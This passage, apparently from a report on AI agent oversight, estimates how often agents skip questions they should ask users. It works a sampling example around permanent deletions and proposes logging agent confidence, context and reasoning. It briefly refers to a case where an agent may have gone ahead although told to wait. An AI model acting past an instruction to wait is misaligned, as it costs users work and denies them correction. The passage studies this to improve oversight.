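To count missed questions in ordinary use, developers need to know what users would have said if the agent had asked. One way to find out is to randomly select a small share of the actions an agent is about to take without asking, and show them to the user first. Suppose a developer does this for 500 out of 10,000 such actions, and that a question takes one minute while a wrong action wastes ten minutes.

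| Kind of action | Shown to the user | Changed by the user | Average time a question saves, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 50 | 18 | 3.6 minutes |
| Anything else | 450 | 2 | 0.04 minutes |

The sample implies that about 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are permanent deletions. The agent should have asked about all of them, including the roughly 640 it would have got right, because asking saves more time on average than it takes. About 40 of the other 9,000 actions would be wrong, but each counts as a missed question only if something known in advance could have distinguished it from the rest. Counting missed questions from a log of only wrong actions would therefore give about 400 instead of about 1,000.

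To help explain why the agent didn't ask, the log should include the agent's confidence just before each action, measured the same way whether or not it asked about the action. It should also keep the exact text in the model's context at that moment. In Yue's case, this would show whether the instruction to wait was still there. The model's reasoning could help show whether it had noticed a gap and gone ahead anyway. Tang and colleagues also recommend saving snapshots of the project, because a conversation often doesn't contain enough information to explain a failure.

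Such a log would contain a lot of private material. Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate requests from other companies' agents into sessions, so it couldn't build the log for those agents by itself. A trial could start with volunteers like those in SWE-chat, who already share their full conversations, including the model's reasoning in more than 6,600 sessions.
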